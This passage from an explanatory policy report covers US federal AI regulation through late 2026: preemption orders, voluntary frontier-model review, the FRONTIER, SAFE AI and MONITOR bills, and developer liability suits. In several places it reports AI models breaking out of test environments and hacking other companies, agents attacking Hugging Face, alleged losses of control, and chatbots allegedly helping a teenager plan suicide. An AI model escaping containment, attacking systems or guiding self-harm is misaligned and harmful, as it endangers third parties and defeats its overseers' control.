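Finally, Trump told his AI and science advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft could not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data centers (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI, and Trump left room for other exceptions. These exceptions apply only to the proposed law, so they do not prevent the task force from challenging a child safety law in court or the Commerce Department from putting one on its list.

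The order does not seem to have discouraged the states much. Six months later they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Illinois then passed its frontier law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

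### The legislative framework of March 2026

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and David Sacks, then his special adviser for AI and crypto, prepared the recommendation that the December order called for. The White House released it on March 20, 2026. It is four pages long and makes 27 recommendations, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026).

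In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." For example, it said states should not be able to regulate the development of AI, burden people for using AI to do something that would be lawful without it, or penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law.

States would keep their zoning powers over data centers, their rules for their own use of AI, and their general laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection. They could also keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws that protect children. This exception may be narrower than the one in the December order, which covered state AI laws on child safety without requiring them to be general. A state law specifically for chatbots that talk to children might have qualified under the old exception but not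 the new one.

The framework would add some federal duties. For example, Congress would require AI services that minors are likely to use to check ages and include features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. It would also protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centers. But Congress would rely on existing regulators and industry standards rather than create a new body to write AI rules. Companies would also get "regulatory sandboxes," similar to the approach in Cruz's bill.

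On frontier models, the administration asked only that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand what the models can do and plan for any dangers. Developers would not have to publish a safety framework, report an incident or undergo an audit. Congress would therefore displace state laws on AI development, such as SB 53, without creating federal versions of their duties. California's suit against OpenAI might survive because it relies on general laws and concerns the company's own testing. But OpenAI could argue that the state was using those laws to regulate AI development indirectly.

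Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the technology industry praised the proposals to preempt state laws and avoid creating a new regulator, but that a lack of consensus in Congress threatened the whole plan. Much as in 2025, lawmakers who wanted duties for frontier developers would have had to give up the state laws for very little in return.

### Voluntary review before release

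In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, and the White House began to consider a larger federal role. Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony. He feared the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, and other technology leaders had reportedly called him about the order, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The final order gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from the 90 it had originally proposed, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

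Trump signed the shorter version on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of military networks, would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." The order therefore sorts models by what they can do, whereas most frontier bills sort them by how much computing went into training them. But the process measures only cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model covered.

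The second was a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building would be covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early. These might include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, although news reports, including PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), described the review as taking place before a model's public release. If a company planned to give a model to partners on September 1 and release it publicly on October 1, the government could receive it as early as August 2, about two months before the public.

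Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or approval for releasing a model. He had little choice because, as the online legal journal Just Security pointed out, the order cited no statute that would support one.

The administration said in early August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not publish the framework, so most of what is known comes from people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing these people, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Several officials from different parts of the administration would take part in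 a review. During the 30 days, they would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit nearly final models instead of early versions.

The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release. This fits the administration's wish to avoid burdening developers, but it leaves a large gap. An open model with the same hacking skills as a covered closed one would not go through the review, even though it would be harder to control. A company can withdraw a closed model found to have a dangerous ability, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

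Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. Industry figures told Semafor that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). Classifying the tests themselves may be justified, since a published test could show attackers which abilities to look for, but it is harder to see why companies should not know the procedure. The secrecy also weakens the White House's argument about start-ups, because a small developer can at least read a state law.

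### No rules, or a new kind of rule?

The White House still had not published the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. Congressional Democrats had pressed for answers earlier that month, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The administration does not seem to have announced a different policy in November or early December. Going by its published documents, it still wanted Congress to preempt burdensome state laws, opposed a new AI regulator, and preferred voluntary review of the most capable closed models to a licensing law.

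Cruz had shown more willingness to bargain. In September, he was discussing a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, described a plan to make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and to let the government block some unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws, creating one national rule, though not a light one. The talks stalled later that month.

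The administration's supporters can argue that voluntary review is consistent with its earlier position, because Trump objects to general regulation of the industry but has always accepted a federal role in national security. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) lists among several earlier measures, already called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers. The March framework asked security agencies to understand the models and consult the companies. The June order gave those agencies a way to do so, and expressly ruled out using the order as authority for a license. The White House also denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation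 and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

Critics think the government's actions matter more than the order's wording. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that companies can no longer treat a government request as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the center-right Foundation for American Innovation, also says the order creates a licensing system in practice. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, an early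 advocate of a moratorium on state AI laws, told Semafor that the new approach looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's.

Both readings are partly right. The administration has consistently opposed state laws and a new regulator since 2025, but its view of what the federal government should do before a release has changed. In March, it wanted officials to understand frontier models, and by late June it was asking a company to hold one back. It had reason to reconsider after Mythos, and changing course after new evidence is not necessarily a fault. But the change makes the promise of one light rule harder to rely on. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, the same objection the White House makes to state laws.

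It is less clear whether the August framework itself works like a license. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models before the framework existed, using export controls rather than the June order. No developer seems to have publicly refused a review since August, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company that refused could still release its model.

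## The case for federal oversight of frontier developers

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 using export controls, which Congress created to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. A bipartisan group of House members accepts that the federal government may sometimes have to stop a model, but wants a statute that sets out when officials may do so, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal. The members also want a permanent office to check frontier developers routinely, so that officials hear about a dangerous model before it becomes an emergency.

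Supporters of federal oversight argue that catastrophic risk is a national problem. If a chatbot helped someone release a contagious virus in Denver, the disease would spread beyond Colorado. Federal agencies are also better placed to judge the danger. Much of what the government knows about nuclear and biological weapons is classified, so state officials usually cannot compare a model's answers with it. The Commerce Department already has a testing office, CAISI. A federal order would also apply in every state.

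The sponsors also distrust voluntary promises. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). She pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, ten representatives from both parties wrote to House leaders on September 16. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and asked for urgent legislation to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

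The case for federal oversight is stronger for testing models against classified weapons data, which only the federal government can do, than for reading published safety frameworks, which any state can do. Relying on the federal government alone is also risky if the president dislikes the law. In June, the White House was skeptical of any bill that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

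### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the chamber's technology legislation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the draft's four titles, which cover frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The sponsors wanted comments from experts and the public before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

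Many of the objections concerned state law. For three years, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks, which mark content as AI-made. It also said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," Roll Call reported. But Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override laws such as the one in Illinois. Since readers disagreed about even the best-known state laws, companies and states would probably have gone to court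 over the others.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, told the Washington Examiner that the bill took the issue seriously but that states should keep leading on AI protections. The draft offered more than the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025, because it paired the three-year freeze with federal duties for frontier developers. But it would also have displaced laws unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as the one on training data, and the main federal duties did not replace them.

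Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only one part of the earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and preempts fewer state laws. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed both versions, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Obernolte's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, had worried about the June draft. In a statement that Trahan's office collected and Capitol Releases republished, she praised the new bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" but still wanted changes. A shorter bill may also move through Congress more easily, since fewer committees can claim jurisdiction over parts of it.

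### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on July 23, and neither had acted on it by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, as it does in California.

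The bill then sorts frontier developers by money. It adds up each company's figures for the past 36 months, together with those of its affiliates:

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's and has the same thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. It adds cyber weapons to California's list of weapon types.

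Information does not count toward the risk if the public can already find it somewhere other than in another AI model. A developer therefore could not defend a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent by showing that a rival's chatbot explains it too.

The secretary of commerce would appoint an under secretary for AI security to run the system. This official would write the detailed rules, receive reports from developers and license the independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private assessors that would check the largest companies.

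### What developers would have to do

All frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially changed model. They would also have to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The June draft had allowed 15 days for incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong.

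The FRONTIER Act defines incidents much more broadly than California's SB 53. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if someone is hurt, while under the federal bill either would count even if no one was. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of the losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit, but the federal bill probably would have, at least to the under secretary.

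Large frontier developers would also have to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Every year, they would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether they had followed it. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. It would also have to join a public federal register, disclose its main owners to the government and report, normally every three months, on the risks of its internal use of models.

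These duties resemble those in the state laws, but the under secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. A company in Illinois could pass its audit by following a framework that commits it to very little. The federal bill would let officials require more, although how much more would depend on the rules they wrote.

The annual auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. A very large frontier developer would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is.

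Suppose an assessor estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a model would contribute to a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss would be $50 million, so the model would pass if the assessor expected $2 billion in benefits, even if most of the benefits went to the company's customers and the whole public carried the risk. The assessor would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, which is much harder than checking a company's accounts.

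The IVO would report to the government and the developer at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether that was enough. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

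Licensed IVOs would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Injured people and the families of those who died could hold an IVO liable only by proving willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take the work without this protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But a merely careless IVO would then risk little beyond losing its license. The bill gives developers no such immunity.

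The fines would be much larger than California's. A developer that broke the reporting or audit rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could therefore owe $30 million. The US attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the federal reports. Letting states sue partly answers the worry that the federal enforcer would be passive, but a state's case would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violation.

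The timetable is slow for a bill whose supporters describe the need as urgent. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, the under secretary would have until August 28 to write the main rules, and existing large developers would have until March 1, 2028 to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. The largest companies would not need an IVO until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to take the work, and the bill sets no deadline for that license.

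### How an emergency order would work

The secretary of commerce's power to stop a model would have no such delay and would cover every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could be limited, for example to one group of users or to versions without a certain safeguard.

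The secretary would first issue a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary judgment that the danger is imminent. Before that, the company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings before the provisional one expired. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts.

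Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on March 1. The company would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing, where the government would have to show adequate evidence for the order. If the company asked on the last day, the department would have to decide by April 10. The secretary could then issue a final order on April 14, a day before the provisional order expired. The final order would last until July 13.

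No court could review the provisional order before the final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose a product for about six weeks before a judge considered whether the danger was real. After the final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to expedite the case. The judge could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

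This is a lot of power for one official, though the sponsors limited it. The secretary would have to send every order to Congress within three days and lift it once the company met the conditions. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have asked a court to block the export controls on its models by arguing that the government had imposed them because of such a risk. The government might have replied that it was worried about something else, such as foreign access to the technology, and the rule would protect companies less if officials could avoid it this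 way.

### Which state laws the July bill would displace

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The word "new" could still cause trouble, because the bill leaves unclear whether it means new since the federal law passed or additional to that law. Courts would probably consider the sponsors' stated aim, but they start with the text.

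States could keep general laws that do not target AI developers, such as the consumer protection law behind California's suit against OpenAI. They could also protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own agencies. California's training data law would probably survive, since it does not concern catastrophic risk.

The July clause is stricter than the June one in one respect, though, because it has no end date, while the June preemption would have ended after three years. The July bill also protects every company that builds or owns an AI model, including those below the 10^26 threshold. States could not require companies below the threshold to report on catastrophic risk, even though the federal bill would not require it either.

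### Three invented developers

The two financial tests can produce strange results. Suppose three hypothetical companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and none has affiliates. Alder sells a popular chatbot, and Birch sells a specialized model to engineering firms. Cedar has raised a lot of money from investors to build a very powerful system but sells almost nothing.

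| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $30 billion | $200 million | $10 million |
| AI spending over 36 months | $45 billion | $3 billion | $20 billion |
| Tier | Very large | Large | Neither |
| Transparency report at release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Framework, registration and yearly audit | Yes | Yes | No |
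| Licensed IVO | Yes | No | No |

Cedar has fewer duties than Birch, even though it spends almost seven times as much and twice the minimum for the very large tier. A company must meet both the spending and revenue tests to enter a tier, and Cedar's revenue, which excludes money from investors, is below even the $50 million minimum for the large tier.

If Cedar used its model only internally, it would not even have to publish a transparency report, because that duty begins at release. The under secretary might hear nothing from Cedar until something went wrong. Yet a company that uses a powerful model for its own research could face some of the dangers that most worry the bill's supporters, including losing control of the model.

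Some real companies are somewhat like Cedar. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, said at the start that it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. *Congress moves at tech pace* cites a $32 billion valuation for the company. If a lab like that trained a frontier model before it had customers, it could stay out of both upper tiers no matter how much it spent.

The sponsors presumably added a revenue test to protect small companies, and a statement in their July release praises the bill for sparing smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. But a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not small, whatever its revenue. If meeting either test were enough, Cedar would be in the top tier, but so would a retailer with $6 billion in sales that trained a single frontier model. A test based only on AI spending would work better.

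The gap would be hard to close without an amendment. The under secretary may raise the financial thresholds but not lower them, and the July preemption clause would stop a state from making Cedar publish a framework or hire an auditor.

### Other gaps in the July text

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The bill's most serious gap may be between the IVO's advice and the emergency order. An IVO can tell a company that its safeguards are inadequate and recommend changes. The company must respond in writing, but the bill sets no fine for refusing to make them. If the danger was serious but not yet imminent, the secretary could not issue an emergency order either. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes a similar complaint, that the government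 could see a lot but act only on large events.

Such a company would face some pressure from publicity, because it would have to publish a redacted version of the IVO's report. The under secretary could also demand another assessment, and the minimum rules for frameworks might help if officials wrote them strictly. Even so, a company with a valuable model and a rival close behind might accept a bad report rather than delay a release.

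The bill tells the under secretary to set the computing threshold so that it covers the developers that present catastrophic risk, but it also allows the official only to raise the threshold afterward. Raising it would help if many harmless models became large enough to cross it. But if more efficient training let dangerous models fall below the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to include them.

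*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong commentary, points out that one line in the definitions creates the under secretary's post. This official would have to write several sets of rules within 180 days, license a new kind of company and review every incident report from developers. The July text authorizes no money for this work, apart from fees to cover the cost of the register. It also does not describe the office's staff, although people who can evaluate frontier models can usually earn far more at the companies that build them.

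The July bill leaves out the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. An IVO or auditor sees a company for only part of the year and may not know what to ask for, while an employee may know that the company skipped a test. Without legal protection, that employee risks being fired for reporting it. The protections were possibly left out because Obernolte, who also sponsored a separate AI whistleblower bill introduced in 2025, wanted to pass that bill on its own. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they are outside the three areas that the July bill takes from the states. But an engineer in a state without such a law would have to rely on older protections that may not cover warnings about AI.

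Some of the problems come from careless drafting. The bill refers several times to lettered parts of its definitions section, such as "subsection (l)," but the definitions are numbered. A judge could work out what the drafters meant, because "l" is the twelfth letter of the alphabet and the twelfth definition is of a frontier model. The definition of an affiliate might cause more trouble. It covers companies connected "through an intermediary," which, read literally, could leave out a parent that owns a lab directly. A rich parent might then argue that its revenue did not count toward the lab's tier.

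### The Senate talks

That summer, Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a stricter rule, a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act mostly requires companies to write plans, report problems and give outsiders access. Under a duty of care, a company could file every report on time and still break the law if it had designed its model carelessly.

The Senate plan would have covered only the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them, according to Stan. The senators had not agreed how much power the government should have to block releases or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any deal must require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. A government tester would not depend on developers for fees, but it would need enough skilled staff to keep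 up with new models.

Cruz canceled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September, he said the committee might still hold one, but the talks stalled by the end of the month. The senators do not seem to have published a text or resumed talks since then. When Democrats take over the Senate in January, Thune and Cruz will lose the posts that let them decide which bills get a vote. Supporters of the duty of care may then find it easier to get a hearing, but they will still need Republican votes to reach 60.

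In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The reaction shows how quickly expectations had risen. In 2025, Congress was debating whether to suspend state AI laws without any federal standard. By the autumn of 2026, critics were comparing a developer's own proposal with a bill that included licensed assessors and emergency orders.

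### The November bills

On November 19, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that deals with some of the main objections. It creates an Office of AI Security, which gives the overseer a firmer basis than one line in the definitions. It also adds corrective orders, which would let the government require a developer to fix a problem and could allow it to act after a critical report even when there is no emergency. The new text makes the federal rules a minimum, so states could set stricter ones.

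The same day, Jacobs, Virginia Democrat Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more openness from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling," according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Beyer said the three were still asking experts and safety leaders for comments on the text.

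They had turned the outline into a discussion draft by December 4, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). By then, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had also proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call the MONITOR Act a full licensing regime and consider the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

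The table compares these proposals with the earlier ones.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main terms | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 4 | Audits for a few developers; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection; titles on other AI issues | Three-year freeze on state laws that specifically regulate AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | H.R. 9925, introduced July 23 | Three tiers of duties; yearly audits; licensed IVOs; incident reports within 72 hours; emergency orders | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports; no end date |
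| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar plan | Talks stalled in late September | Duty of care; power to block some releases; appeal to federal court | Federal law overrides state AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act, revised text | Released November 19 | Office of AI Security; corrective orders; power to block dangerous models | Federal floor |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline of November 19, then a discussion draft | Frameworks; incident reports; outside checks; civil penalties; emergency authority | Federal floor |
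| MONITOR Act | Proposed by early December | Government approval before release | Stronger state laws remain |

None of the three latest bills would displace stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." The November 19 texts came about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers. Their sponsors may have felt less need to give up state laws for Republican votes, but that cannot explain the position of Maloy, who wanted to let Utah set its own safeguards. The change also leaves the sponsors with less to offer companies, because preemption was their main inducement for companies to accept a federal regulator.

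A White House body called the SI Force has also told developers to bring in outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Hashim and colleagues. The sponsors could argue that this makes a statute more useful, because Congress could decide who may act as an auditor and what happens after a bad report, and a later president could not cancel those rules alone.

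## The case for liability: making developers pay for harm

Advocates of liability want to make a developer pay for the harm its models cause and let it work out how to prevent that harm. Officials then don't have to know in advance which safeguards a new model needs. The sponsors of the federal bills instead want to tell developers what to publish, whom to let in and when to stop.

The argument for liability is that developers know more about their models than regulators do. A developer has the test results, knows which safeguards it left out to save time, and has a fair idea of what its next model will be able to do. Regulators find out later, and often learn only what they ask about. Officials writing rules in 2023 for chatbots that answered questions would probably not have thought of agents that break into another company's servers. A company that expects to pay for the damage from such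 a break-in has a reason to guard against it even if no rule covers it.

Liability also determines who pays for harm. A company that keeps the profits from a hurried release while strangers pay for the accidents will rush releases too often. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the California Attorney General argues that no one who relies on a computer should have to pay for defenses against an AI company's unsafe experiments. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applied the same reasoning to much larger disasters in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

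Courts can already make developers pay for some harms without a new agency or an act of Congress. A victim who wins also gets money, which they would not get from a fine under a law like California's SB 53.

### What an injured person has to prove

Most of the rules come from state tort law, which sets out when one person must compensate another for an injury. Judges have built it up case by case. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he can safely combine two heart medicines. He takes both and dies, and his widow sues the developer.

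If the widow sues for negligence, she has to prove that the developer owed her husband a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, that this failure caused his death, and that the law compensates her loss. The two sides will probably argue most about what counted as reasonable. Under a test Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, leaving out a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the expected harm, meaning the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage. If a $200,000 filter for drug interactions would have prevented an expected $1 million in injuries, the developer should have installed it. But the widow has to show that such a filter was feasible, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files.

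In a product liability claim, the widow could argue that the chatbot itself was defectively designed or came without an adequate warning. To prove a design defect in many states, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the death. In others, she could argue that the chatbot was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Lawyers often call this strict liability because the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful, although arguments over alternative designs raise many of the same issues as a negligence claim.

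She would also have to persuade the judge that a chatbot is a product, and courts have usually refused to treat ideas and information as products. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The judges held that the book's contents were not a product.

Strict liability in its fullest form applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The victim has to prove only that the activity caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. Weil argues that courts should treat the training and release of some advanced models this way, but no American court seems to have done so.

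The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when a developer takes reasonable care and still causes harm. Victims bear the loss under a negligence rule, whereas strict liability shifts it to the developer. Nobody yet knows how to make a frontier model fully reliable, so reasonable care might not prevent a large share of accidents.

### Two families' suits

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent American suit over a death linked to a chatbot. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after talking for months with characters on an app made by Character Technologies. That October she sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and deceptive business practices. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's words were protected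 speech.

Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue on May 21, 2025. She declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction gets around the mushroom case, but it will be hard to apply because a chatbot's design consists largely of choices about what it will say. No higher court reviewed the ruling, and the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families before a jury heard the case.

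*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar questions in a California state court. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include negligence, strict product liability for a defective design and missing warnings, and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. They later also alleged that OpenAI had loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm in the year before Adam died.

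OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. No verdict seems to have been reported by early December 2026. Dozens of other private suits against the company were under way by October, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

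OpenAI is still contesting whether a chatbot is a product, the point on which Conway ruled for Garcia. Three of the private suits concern the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. The accused gunman had used ChatGPT. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the three suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

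### Attorneys general as plaintiffs

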